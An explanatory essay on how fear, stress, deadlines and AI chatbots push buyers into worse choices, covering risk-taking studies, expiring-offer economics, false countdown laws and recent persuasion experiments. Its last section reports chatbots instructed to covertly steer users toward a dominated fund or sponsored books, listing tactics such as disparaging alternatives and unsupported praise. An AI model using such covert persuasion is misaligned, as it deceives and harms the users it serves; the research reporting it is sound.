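The studies of fear and anger do not show that a warning can make someone mistake a 5% danger for an 80% one. When protection is cheap, a much smaller error is enough to make the saver overpay. A $100 fee would seem fair if the danger were 10%, so she would only have to mistake 5% for 10%. She would lose just $50 on average, but a seller with a million customers could make a lot of money from such errors.

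### Why stress can make people refuse to pay

The $600 fee is a certain loss, and people often gamble to avoid one. They tend to play safe with possible gains and take risks with possible losses, a pattern psychologists call the reflection effect. Anthony Porcelli and Mauricio Delgado of Rutgers University tested whether stress strengthens it, in an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *From Stress to Financial Mess*. Volunteers held a hand in ice-cold or room-temperature water, then chose between safer and riskier financial gambles. The reflection effect was stronger after the cold water. If that holds for the saver, stress should make her more inclined to keep her $600 and accept the risk.

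A simple model shows how strong this tendency would have to be. Suppose that losing x dollars hurts by x^ρ, where a ρ below 1 means that each further dollar hurts a little less than the one before. The saver pays if 600^ρ < p × 1,000^ρ, or p > 0.6^ρ. With ρ at 0.92, the average in one large experiment, she pays if she thinks the danger is above 62.5%. If stress lowered ρ to 0.5, that threshold would rise to 77%, and at 0.4 it would be 82%.

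A saver who believes the danger is 80% will therefore pay unless stress changes her attitude to losses enormously. If she believes it is 65%, a fall in ρ from 0.92 to 0.8 would make her refuse. Stress is most likely to prevent a sale when the customer was only just convinced.

In *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016) tested 120 people on two days each. On each day, participants put an arm in near-freezing or lukewarm water for three minutes and later made 150 choices about money, some of which counted for real. The cold water raised their levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, but did not change their attitude to risk or how consistently they chose. They gave losses about 2.2 times the weight of gains whether or not they were stressed.

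This is good evidence against a general effect of stress on risk taking, but the experiment did not include the saver's choice. In 120 of the questions, people could either accept a gamble with an even chance of winning one amount or losing another, or decline it and get nothing. The other 30 involved only gains. No question let people accept a certain loss to avoid a bigger one, so the result doesn't rule out Porcelli and Delgado's finding on losses.

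*Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) combined 32 sets of results and found that stressed people took slightly more risks and made slightly worse decisions (d = 0.17, or 0.17 of a standard deviation). The effect appeared after psychological stressors, such as giving a speech, but not after physical ones, such as cold water. A frightening message is a psychological stressor, so it may affect the saver more than cold water affected people in the experiments.

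Individual studies disagree about how stress affects risk-taking. Lighthall, Mather and Gorlick (2009), in *Acute Stress Increases Sex Differences in Risk Seeking*, found that stress made men take more risks and women fewer in a computer game. But *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists later experiments that found no difference between the sexes, or found that stressed men were cautious. *Making decisions immediately post-stress* reports fewer risky choices straight after stress, in a task that involved only gains. Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues (2016), in *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk*, compared 14 stressed people with 12 others two hours after the stress. The stressed group gambled less on gains and about the same on losses, but a study that small could easily miss an effect.

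Timing may explain some of this. Stephan Pabst and colleagues found that people avoided risk 5 and 18 minutes after the stress began but took more risks at 28 minutes, when cortisol peaked. If that pattern is reliable, the saver with a 15-minute deadline would have to decide while she is still cautious.

Whether the person knows the odds probably matters more. When an experimenter states them, stress cannot make the danger seem more likely, so any change in behaviour must have another cause, such as a different taste for risk. Warnings like the chatbot's seldom give odds, so the saver has to guess them, and fear can raise her guess. A frightened person would probably pay when the odds are vague, the fee is small and the seller promises complete protection. She would probably gamble if she knew the odds and the fee was a large, obvious loss, which is closer to the choices in Kirchler and colleagues'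 experiments on haste.

### Threats that come with a way out

A seller who frightens people also has to convince them that buying will help. The communication researcher Kim Witte explained why in the extended parallel process model, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative Fear* describes as one of the most widely used theories of fear appeals. In this model, a person first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial, she ignores the message. If it seems serious, she considers whether the recommended action would work and whether she could manage it. If she thinks both are true, she takes the action, which Witte calls danger control. Otherwise she tries to get rid of the fear, which Witte calls fear control, perhaps by deciding that the danger is exaggerated or by getting annoyed with the sender.

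The warning "your account is at risk" comes with a button that says "protect it now" because the saver can press it easily and it seems to solve the whole problem. The pairing also steers her away from other solutions. Changing her password might remove the same danger for free, but a company selling protection has no reason to have its chatbot suggest that.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015), the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals, covers 127 papers and 27,372 people. Fear appeals had an average effect of d = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would score higher than one from the comparison group about 58% of the time. The effect was larger when the message told people what they could do about the threat, and when it recommended doing something once, as a purchase usually is, rather than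 repeatedly.

Research on vaccination messages offers weaker evidence that frightening people gets them to act. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal*, a meta-analysis, found that messages about risk slightly increased people's sense of being at risk (d = 0.16). The effect on their intention to get vaccinated was about as small (d = 0.14) and could have been due to chance. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured what people did. In that study, a flipchart about tetanus led to the same number of vaccinations with or without a fear appeal.

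The gap between fear and behavior is clearest in driving campaigns. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* combined 13 experiments in which threatening messages frightened people a good deal (a correlation of 0.64) but had no detectable effect on how they drove. A seller who uses pressure has an easier job than a road-safety campaign, because the customer only has to press a button once, while she is still afraid. Fear appeals might therefore work better in sales than in public health, but these meta-analyses do not test that.

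People resist frightening messages in several ways. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described in 1953. People may stop paying attention, become hostile to the person delivering the message, or forget the message or play down the threat. Witte's model predicts these reactions when the threat is serious but the proposed way to avoid it is unconvincing. A saver who has already bought two protection products from the same bank might react this way to a third warning.

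Researchers still disagree about how common such resistance is. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes the opposing view of critics such as Gerjo Kok, who argue that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. The disagreement may partly be about how often people believe in the solution they are offered. In *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger*, young people saw one of four kinds of warning. Only the kind that combined a serious threat with an effective way to avoid it made them feel significantly more threatened, and that result was barely significant. Those who felt more threatened were angrier as well as more afraid, so even a well-designed fear appeal can turn some people against the sender.

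### Excitement as well as fear

Sellers can also impair people's judgement by making them pleasantly excited. In *Emotional arousal may increase susceptibility to fraud in older and younger adults*, Kircanski and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned people aged 30 to 40 and 65 to 85 to a task meant to leave them pleasantly excited, unpleasantly worked up or calm. The researchers then showed them misleading advertisements and asked whether they would buy the products. Both kinds of strong emotion made people say they were more likely to buy, and the effect did not differ significantly between the age groups.

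The pleasantly excited people were also more interested, which an exaggerated sense of danger cannot explain. *Victimization mechanisms and countermeasures in telecom network fraud* suggests that the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge something by how one feels about it, might explain their interest. An offer that feels good seems both more rewarding and less risky. Excitement would then make the offer look better than it is by making buying seem safer, while fear does so by making not buying seem more dangerous.

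The experiment has some weaknesses. The effect appeared among participants who felt the intended emotion, and people whose emotions are easy to stir may also be easier to persuade. The researchers asked participants what they intended to buy but did not have them spend any money. The advertisements were also misleading, and a fair test would need good offers too.

### When fear is useful

Fear can also prevent expensive mistakes. If the danger to the saver's $1,000 really is 80% and she calmly puts it at 5%, she will refuse the $600 protection and be $200 worse off on average. A frightening message that corrected her estimate would help her. Anxious people may also decide better in some situations. *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance* found that stress generally made decisions under uncertainty worse, partly because people neglected long-term rewards. But under stress, people who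 were more anxious by nature tended to do better when they did not know the odds.

Whether the saver should act on her fear depends on how often the sender gives the same warning when nothing is wrong. Suppose that 5% of accounts are in danger, and a careful bank warns 90% of those customers and 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 customers, it warns 450 of the 500 in danger and 95 of the other 9,500. A customer who gets the warning then has an 83% chance (450 in 545) of being in danger, so paying $600 to avoid a $1,000 loss is reasonable. A bank that wants to sell more protection might send the same frightening message to every customer, and then a customer who gets it still has only a 5% chance of being in danger.

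## Why offers expire, and what an expiry date tells the buyer

A deadline can change the decision of someone who feels neither hurried nor afraid. A saver who reads every word of an offer and reasons about it perfectly may still accept a worse deal than she otherwise would if she can't come back to it later. An expiring offer, which economists call an exploding offer, is one the seller withdraws unless the buyer accepts by a deadline.

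### A calm buyer's arithmetic

Suppose the saver has found one protected account and could look at another before choosing. Looking would cost her $5 in time and trouble. The second account is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to her after fees, and she won't know how much until she looks. How much must the first account be worth to her for her to accept it without looking at the second?

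If she can come back to the first offer, the most she can lose by looking at the second is $5. If the first offer is worth x dollars, the second beats it with probability (100 − x)/100, and when it does, it is better by (100 − x)/2 on average. Looking therefore gains her (100 − x)²/200 on average, before the $5 cost. The gain equals the cost when x is about 68, so she accepts at once only if the first offer is worth at least about $68.

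If the first offer expires, she has to give it up to look at the second. The second account is worth $50 on average, or $45 after the cost of looking, so she should now accept any first offer worth more than $45.

| Worth of the first offer | She can come back | She has to decide now |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | Looks, then returns and buys 30% of the time | Refuses |
| $60 | Looks, then returns and buys 60% of the time | Accepts |
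| $80 | Accepts | Accepts |

With the $60 offer, the deadline raises the seller's chance of a sale from 60% to 100%. It costs the saver $3, because looking further with the offer as a fallback would have been worth $63 to her on average. She loses this money because the seller has removed one of her options, not because she has made a mistake or lowered her response caution, as the hurried buyer does in the accumulation model.

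The $30 offer shows how a deadline can lose the seller a sale. Some buyers with a poor first offer would have looked around, found something even worse and come back, but they can't accept an offer that has expired.

### How sellers profit from stopping the search

*Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2013) examines when a seller gains by making it difficult for buyers to return. Its model assumes a rational buyer who can learn what the alternative is worth only by leaving. In the saver's case, a deadline wins customers who value the offer at between $45 and $68 and loses some who value it at less than $45. If buyers' valuations are spread evenly, the gains and losses cancel exactly. An expiring offer does better than an open one when high valuations are more common than low ones, and worse when they are less common.

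Gentler tactics, such as a discount for buying on the first visit or a deposit that holds the price, are profitable more often. In an example from Armstrong and Zhou, the product and the alternative are each equally likely to be worth any amount up to a maximum. If that maximum is $100, looking elsewhere costs about $5.60 and the best single price is about $28. At that price, only 20% of buyers buy without looking elsewhere.

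The seller can do better by charging $28 today and $40 to anyone who comes back. Then 70% of customers buy without looking elsewhere, profit rises by 13% and buyers are 2% worse off. A deposit of about $8 earns the seller the same profit, but the buyers' loss is about twice as large. An expiring offer at $28 earns the seller no more than an open offer and leaves buyers 6% worse off. This seller should therefore prefer a "today only" discount to an expiring offer, and a buyer who gets the discount may not notice that the seller is discouraging her from looking elsewhere.

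Sellers have a second reason to charge returning customers more. Someone who comes back has probably found nothing better, so she is less likely to walk away from a higher price. Suppose the saver expects to pay $28 and would pay $1 to avoid the trouble of returning. She will return only if the product is worth at least $29 to her, so the seller can charge $29 without losing her. If buyers foresee this, only those who value the product at $30 or more will return, and the seller can then charge $30. The same reasoning applies at each higher price until nobody comes back. Armstrong and Zhou show that the result is the same as if the seller had made an expiring offer, even though the seller has announced no deadline. The seller could prevent this only by making a binding promise about the later price.

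All of this requires the seller to recognise returning customers. Supermarkets mostly can't, but telephone sellers can, and so can a bank whose chatbot talks to logged-in customers. It also matters that buyers discover the tactic only after they arrive, because otherwise they could first visit the sellers that don't punish them for leaving.

In the case Armstrong and Zhou study, when two competing sellers both discourage searching, prices rise and buyers get products that suit them less well, yet the sellers usually earn less than if both let customers return. Each seller still has a reason to discourage searching, whatever the other does.

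### Do expiring offers work on real people?

In the laboratory, people sometimes refuse expiring offers that they should accept. *Search deterrence in experimental consumer goods markets* (Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang, 2018) describes an experimental market in which sellers would earn the most by making expiring offers. When buyers departed from the best strategy, they were three times more likely to do so by rejecting an expiring offer than by accepting one. Sellers were also reluctant to make these offers, though less so when the buyers were computerised. An earlier version, *Exploding Offers with Experimental Consumer Goods* (Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang, 2014), reports that sellers made too few expiring offers even after allowing for the extra rejections, and suggests that this was due to preference rather than miscalculation. A chatbot set up by a company to maximise sales would not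 have this reluctance unless its designers built it in.

The buyers did not complain of unfairness when Brown and colleagues surveyed them afterwards, which suggests that resentment does not explain the rejections. Buyers who did worse on a test of resisting intuitive wrong answers rejected more of the offers they should have accepted. The researchers concluded that some people's quick reaction to an expiring offer is to avoid it.

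In *Ultimatum Deadlines*, Tang, Bearden and Tsetlin (2009) let proposers choose how long an offer stayed open while the recipient waited for alternatives. On average, the shortest deadline that recipients would accept was the one that maximised their expected earnings. Proposers tended to set deadlines that were too short, and so lost acceptances that slightly longer deadlines would have won. According to the theory, proposers should allow more time when they are unsure of the recipient's situation, unless the uncertainty is very large.

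A longer deadline can also help the seller. In *Deadlines, Offer Timing, and the Search for Alternatives*, Zorc and Tsetlin point out that someone who already holds a decent offer becomes choosier about the alternatives. If the saver can keep a $60 offer for a week, she will turn down a $55 rival offer that she might otherwise have taken. In their model, this effect is strong enough in some settings that the seller does better with a longer deadline.

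An expiring offer can also backfire after the buyer accepts it. In an experiment by Lau, Bearden and Tsetlin, people could punish the person whose offer they had just accepted, and they tended to punish those who had set deadlines. An employer who rushes a recruit into signing may face similar retaliation for years. A seller who never deals with the customer again has much less to fear, unless the customer can cancel.

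*Take it or leave it* (Sugden, Wang and Zizzo, 2019) reports the most informative experiment on pressured offers, which separated the effect of having little time from the effect of losing the chance to compare. The 209 participants, mostly students, had a budget for buying an imaginary good and kept whatever they didn't spend. In each round, six prices appeared one after another on a screen. Most stayed available until the end of the round, but in half of the rounds one of the first three lasted only until the next price appeared, 4 or 12 seconds later. Participants knew how the computer drew the prices.

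The researchers then estimated how often people accepted an expiring offer that was worth exactly as much, on average, as continuing to search. Someone who cared only about average earnings would have been indifferent. Participants accepted 55% of the time when they had four seconds and 69% when they had 12. The result surprised readers of early drafts, so Sugden and colleagues repeated the experiment with 136 new people and a wider range of time limits.

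| Time to decide | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | – | 32% |
| 4 seconds | 55% | 52% |
| 8 seconds | – | 55% |
| 12 seconds | 69% | 70% |
| 18 seconds | – | 61% |

The two-second figure is probably low because people who were still thinking when time ran out were counted as refusing. Across the other limits, acceptance again tended to rise with the time available. After seeing the results, Sugden and colleagues guessed that people with more time dwell on the contrast between a price they can see and prices they have to imagine, which makes the certain option more attractive.

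Haste did not make people's choices noticeably more erratic here, as it did in Olschewski and Rieskamp's experiments. In the first experiment, people passed over a cheaper available offer 1.7% of the time under both limits. But the task was easy, and even with a 12-second limit most decisions took less than four seconds. The saver has terms to read and a sender to identify, so a short deadline could still damage her judgement in ways that would not show up in this experiment. Still, the results support the idea that sellers gain mainly because customers can't compare offers, and that customers' dislike of uncertainty adds to the gain.

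This result seems to conflict with Brown's, since Sugden's participants leaned toward expiring offers and Brown's leaned away from them. Sugden and colleagues summarise an experiment by Huck and Wallace that supports Sugden's result. People who could return to a shop searched too much, while those facing an expiring offer searched too little, although many seem not to have realised that the first shop's later price could be lower. Brown's experiment included human sellers who chose whether to apply pressure, whereas Sugden's offers came from a computer at random. Buyers may be warier when somebody has chosen the deadline, but none of these experiments tests that separately.

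### The deadline as evidence

Buyers have reason to be wary of a deadline if bad offers have deadlines more often than good ones. Suppose that 10% of offers are bad, and that 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones have a deadline. Out of 1,000 offers, 80 of the 100 bad ones and 180 of the 900 good ones have a deadline. An offer with a deadline then has a 31% chance of being bad (80/260). Without a deadline, the chance is 2.7% (20/740).

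This raises the calm buyer's threshold, which the earlier arithmetic had lowered. When she could trust an expiring offer, it only had to be worth $45 for her to accept it. If 31% of such offers turn out to be worth nothing, one that looks worth $60 is worth about $42 on average, so she should leave. An offer now has to look worth $65 before she should accept it, which is almost as much as the $68 she required when she could come back. A buyer who draws the right conclusion from the deadline therefore takes away most of what the seller gained by setting it.

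The other 69% of offers with deadlines are good, so a buyer who treated every deadline as proof of fraud would usually be wrong and would miss many worthwhile deals. If an offer can be checked, a 31% chance that it is bad is usually reason enough to check it.

These figures are only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on them. Deadlines are normal in some markets, because a fare may rise as a plane fills up and a lender can't hold an interest rate forever. If 80% of good offers also had deadlines, seeing a deadline would leave the chance of a bad offer at 10%. If half of them did, the chance would be 15%. The share of offers that are bad to begin with matters just as much. Perhaps half of unexpected messages about a compromised bank account are fraudulent. With the same 80% and 20%, four out of five of those with a deadline would be fraudulent.

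A sale whose end date is known weeks ahead is much weaker evidence of a bad offer than a 15-minute limit that begins when the saver opens a message. A department store's January sale, for example, ends on the same day for everybody and leaves plenty of time to visit other shops. Sugden and colleagues distinguish such sales from offers that start a separate, short clock for each customer, because only the second kind prevents comparison. Shops may hold ordinary sales for several reasons, such as getting customers who keep putting off a purchase to decide.

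If buyers learn to distrust deadlines, dishonest sellers have a reason to drop them, and once they use deadlines no more often than honest sellers do, a deadline is no longer a warning sign. A seller whose product is merely overpriced can drop the deadline and keep many of his customers. Dropping it is riskier for a fraudster whose story could be disproved by one call to the bank, because it could give the buyer time to make that call. Deadlines should therefore remain a warning sign longest for offers that buyers would reject if they checked them.

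Buyers may also draw the wrong conclusion from past offers. In Sugden's experiments, people accepted expiring offers more often if earlier ones had turned out to offer the best price available, even though each round was independent. Outside the laboratory, a customer who has had a few real last-minute bargains might similarly trust the next countdown, and she will rarely find out what she would have been offered if she had waited.

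### Wanting something because it is scarce

A deadline can also make people want the product more, an effect not covered so far. If the saver values an account at $40, she should refuse the offer even when it is about to expire. If the words "last chance" make the account feel worth $50, she will accept.

*Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) combined 416 results from 74 works on how people respond when a product is hard to get. Scarcity raised people's intention to buy by 0.31 of a standard deviation, based on 193 results from 22,655 participants. Time limits alone raised it by 0.34, based on 27 results, which means someone who saw a time limit would be keener to buy than someone who didn't about 60% of the time. Limited supply and high demand had similar effects. Scarcity also made products seem better in quality and raised the amount people were willing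 to pay (both by 0.47).

This may happen because people assume that scarce things are good, expect to regret missing out, or enjoy feeling like clever shoppers when they beat a deadline. Sugden and colleagues tested the role of regret by varying whether people who accepted an expiring offer would learn what they had missed, and found no effect. The possible regrets in their experiment were small, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of regret when the offer is a house or a job.

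The evidence is better on what people say they would buy than on what they actually buy. Of the 193 results on intentions, 178 came from hypothetical situations. The other 15 gave a similar average of 0.35, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.61.

Time limits had an effect of 0.32 on products people buy for pleasure and almost none (0.02) on practical ones, though the second figure rests on only six results. The effect was large (0.63, from nine results) for products people care about a lot. A protected savings account is practical, but the saver also cares about it, so these averages don't clearly predict how a time limit would affect her. Scarcity of all kinds had about twice the effect on unfamiliar brands as on familiar ones, which helps unknown sellers.

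Scarcity can also send customers to a competitor. In the first of four experiments in *Beyond the Shelf*, a paper on online shopping, time limits made people more inclined to look for the same product at other shops. A shop that sells the same headphones as everyone else may therefore make a customer want them but lose the sale to another shop, unless the time limit is too short for the customer to look around.

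### False countdowns on shopping sites

Many countdown timers are false, but most shops don't have a false one. Mathur and colleagues judged 40% of the timers they tested in 2019 to be deceptive, and at most around 1.4% of the shopping sites they crawled had a deceptive timer. In a check of 399 online shops, published in January 2023, the European Commission and national consumer authorities found false timers on 42, or about 11%. The difference may come at least partly from which shops each group checked, so it is poor evidence of a trend.

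In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested how several such designs affect sales of an offer much like the saver's, a plan to protect against identity theft. About 11% of the American adults who saw a plain choice accepted the plan. The share was 26% with mildly manipulative screens, such as one that labelled acceptance as the recommended option, and 42% with aggressive ones, which made people work through several more screens to refuse.

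In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the tactics separately. Hiding information, asking confusing questions and making refusal difficult worked well, but telling people that they must act now did not make them more likely to accept. This fits Barton's meta-analysis, in which time limits had a negligible effect for practical products. It also fits the theory of search deterrence, since people taking an online survey probably weren't going to compare identity-protection plans. A countdown might have more effect on someone who was about to look at other offers.

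### The law on false time limits

The European Union has the most explicit ban on false time limits. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including falsely telling consumers that a product or its terms will be available only for a very short time in order to make them decide immediately. Authorities don't have to show that anyone bought anything because of the claim. The Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms from using deceptive or manipulative designs, but this ban doesn't apply to practices the 2005 directive covers.

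A real deadline set only to stop buyers from comparing offers is harder to challenge. The list covers false claims, so an authority would have to use the directive's general rules and show that the seller had, for example, put undue pressure on customers, and that this was likely to change their decisions.

Since June 2026, member states have had to apply a directive, adopted in 2023, that gives extra protection to customers buying financial products at a distance. It bars sellers from designing their websites or apps to deceive or manipulate customers, or to impair their ability to decide freely. It also lets customers dealing with a chatbot ask for a person. The saver could then question someone about the 15 minutes, though that person might not be independent of the bank.

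The European Commission plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with manipulative design more broadly than the existing directives do. It consulted the public in 2025, and its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the fourth quarter. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on any proposal, which usually takes well over a year. In late 2026, sellers are therefore still subject to the existing directives.

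Britain kept the EU's ban on false time limits after Brexit and has made it easier to enforce. Since April 2025 the ban has been part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets the Competition and Markets Authority rule for itself that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Previously the authority had to go to court or persuade companies to change, as in 2024, when the discount site Wowcher formally promised to change how it used countdown timers.

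The United States has no equivalent federal list. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a general ban on deceptive practices, which covers claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A false countdown can easily meet that test, and FTC staff included baseless timers in a 2022 report on manipulative design. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away the power it had most often used to recover customers' money. The FTC has no authority over banks, although a separate federal law bans deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance. State law can be more specific. California, for example, prohibits false statements about whether or why a price has been reduced, and lets consumers sue.

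## How far an AI adviser moves a choice, and whether short time adds to it

A chatbot can change what people buy even when they face no deadline. In recent experiments on investing and shopping, chatbots instructed to promote one option moved roughly 25 to 40 people in every 100 towards it. It is much less clear whether a deadline would add to this effect, because researchers have mostly studied deadlines and AI persuaders separately.

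### Two funds, one of them worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had 2,300 people set up a small savings plan online. In each of six periods, each person received 100 units of play money, worth 25p, and decided how much to put into an index fund. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. The first charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the second charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

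Neither provider looks obviously worse, but one of them nearly always is. If someone invests x units each period, what she ends up with is proportional to

(x − 2) × 0.91 with the first provider, and (x − 6) × 0.97 with the second.

The index multiplies both providers' figures by the same amount, so changes in the index never affect which is larger. The first provider's figure is higher at 50 units (43.7 to 42.7), but the second's is higher at 100 units (91.2 to 89.2), and the ranking switches at about 67. The provider with the lower figure is a dominated option, so choosing it is an error.

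Some people chose alone. Others first had to send at least one message to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the two providers, picked at random. It had to steer undecided people subtly, reply in no more than three short sentences, and never mention that it was committed to one side. The instructions included no particular arguments, deadlines or threats. When not told to take sides, the same model identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 test cases, so its bad advice came from the instructions and not from difficulty with the calculations.

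Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. The table gives the share who did so with each kind of adviser.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. If it were equally likely to promote either, its users would choose correctly about 61% of the time, slightly less often than people with no adviser. Consulting it would improve users' choices on average only if it promoted the better fund more than about 55% of the time.

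Even people who did well on their own were easy to mislead. Among those who had invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund. Among those who had invested less, 28.1% chose correctly without advice, and 74.4% did when the chatbot promoted the better fund. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people picked the lower percentage fee, a rule that suits large investments. If so, many of those who had invested more were right without knowing why, which would have made them easier to persuade.

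The bank's chatbot was the same program, but the researchers told investors that it came from their bank and that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which provider the investors chose. This disclosure did not weaken the chatbot's influence in either direction. But investors did not learn which choice would earn the bonus, so even a suspicious investor could not tell which way to correct for it. The result is good evidence that a vague notice of the adviser's interest does not reduce its influence, but weaker evidence about a specific notice, such as "we earn more if you choose the second fund".

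The human advisers were other participants, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they had to promote. Switching the fund that lay advisers promoted changed the share of correct choices by 31 points, compared with 55 for the bank's chatbot, so the chatbot clearly outdid them. Lay advisers may not have known which fund was better, and they had to type their own arguments. The difference was 44 points for people who said they worked as financial advisers. Only 200 investors talked to one of these professionals, and most of the gap between the professionals and the chatbots could be chance, so it is doubtful whether the chatbot outdid them.

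The main reason for caution is that mistakes cost participants very little. Someone who invested all 100 units lost about 6p on average by choosing the dominated fund, so participants had little reason to work through the fees. The saver with $10,000 at stake has far more reason to check. But the loss was about 2% of the fund's final value, and investors with real money overlook differences of that size too.

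The persuasion was also quick. The most common conversation was one message and one reply, and few people sent more than three messages. People steered to the worse fund by the neutral chatbot rated its advice 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.08 among those it steered to the better fund. A chatbot like this would have plenty of time to persuade customers before a short deadline, and they might not complain afterwards.

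### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a choice with no right answer. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one book to keep from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of early 2026. The software picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so on average they were no better or worse than the rest, and someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

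Afterwards the researchers asked people whether the site or chatbot had favoured any books, and if so, which ones. The last column of the table shows how accurately people identified those books. Anyone who noticed no favouring scored zero.

| How sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
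| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. When the chatbot was told to persuade people, the share who chose a sponsored book more than doubled. The five models did not differ reliably. Telling the chatbot to hide what it was doing made it less effective, because it then had to treat the other books more fairly. Even so, it led many more people to choose a sponsored book than a good position on the page did.

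In the labelled version, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, and marked each of these "Sponsored". The share of people choosing a promoted product was 5.7 percentage points lower than in the unlabelled version, a difference that could be due to chance. The labels may still have had an effect, since the data are also compatible with a reduction of about 15 points. Even a reduction that large would have left the chatbot far more influential than the search page.

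These labels were more informative than the notice in Greubel's experiment because they identified which products to be wary of. But readers who ignored them lost nothing on average, since the sponsored books were as good as the others. Neither experiment tested labels on products that were worse than the alternatives, or warnings that identified each tactic as the chatbot used it.

Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone $1 in place of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots produced real conviction. But about two thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, which may instead mean that most of them cared little about which book they got and were therefore easy to sway. When people learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their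 book fell by about five points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by one point in the search group.

### What the chatbots did to persuade

Two of the researchers read samples of the conversations and listed eleven tactics. They used three language models to look for these tactics in all 1,207 conversations with a persuasive chatbot, and counted a tactic as present only when all three models agreed.

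In the version with neither labels nor concealment, chatbots used glowing language about sponsored books far more often than about the others, a difference of 96 percentage points. They were also more likely to connect sponsored books to the reader's own tastes (65 points) and to make flattering claims about a book's reception that the catalogue did not support (43 points). Claims that contradicted the catalogue were rare (3 points). The chatbots added caveats to their descriptions of the other books (55 points) or described them in a flat, minimal way (42 points).

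Making the alternatives look worse predicted a reader's choice of the sponsored book better than praising that book did. Other things equal, a reader was about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book if the chatbot had added caveats to all the others and none to that one. The figure was 19 points for describing the others flatly and 12 for appealing to the reader's tastes. These are correlations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics. A reader who already liked the sponsored book might have said things that led the chatbot to describe the others less enthusiastically.

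The eleven tactics include neither urgency nor scarcity. The researchers built their list from what they found in the conversations, so urgency was probably uncommon in the samples they read, but they did not count it. An e-book can't sell out, so the chatbots had little basis for urgency. The experiment therefore shows strong persuasion but did not measure any contribution from urgency, and evidence on false urgency and other manipulative cues has to come from elsewhere.

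Disparaging the alternatives and setting a deadline can both discourage buyers from comparing products. Armstrong and Zhou's sellers gain by making it harder for buyers to look elsewhere. A chatbot that makes every other product sound dull gives the buyer little reason to look, though she still can. If that already stops most people from comparing, a deadline might add little, though it would add more for those who still meant to compare.

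### When an AI persuader outdoes a paid person

Greubel's lay advisers had little to work with, so they are a weak standard of comparison. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used questions that anyone could argue about. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. During the quiz, a persuader chatted with them and argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned, which was sometimes wrong. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their chat partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input might not help.

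Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, persuaded people taking a quiz to choose its assigned answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for paid humans. Both did well when they argued for the right answer, and Claude led by only 3.5 points. Claude succeeded 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 35.4% for the humans. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. That fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did.

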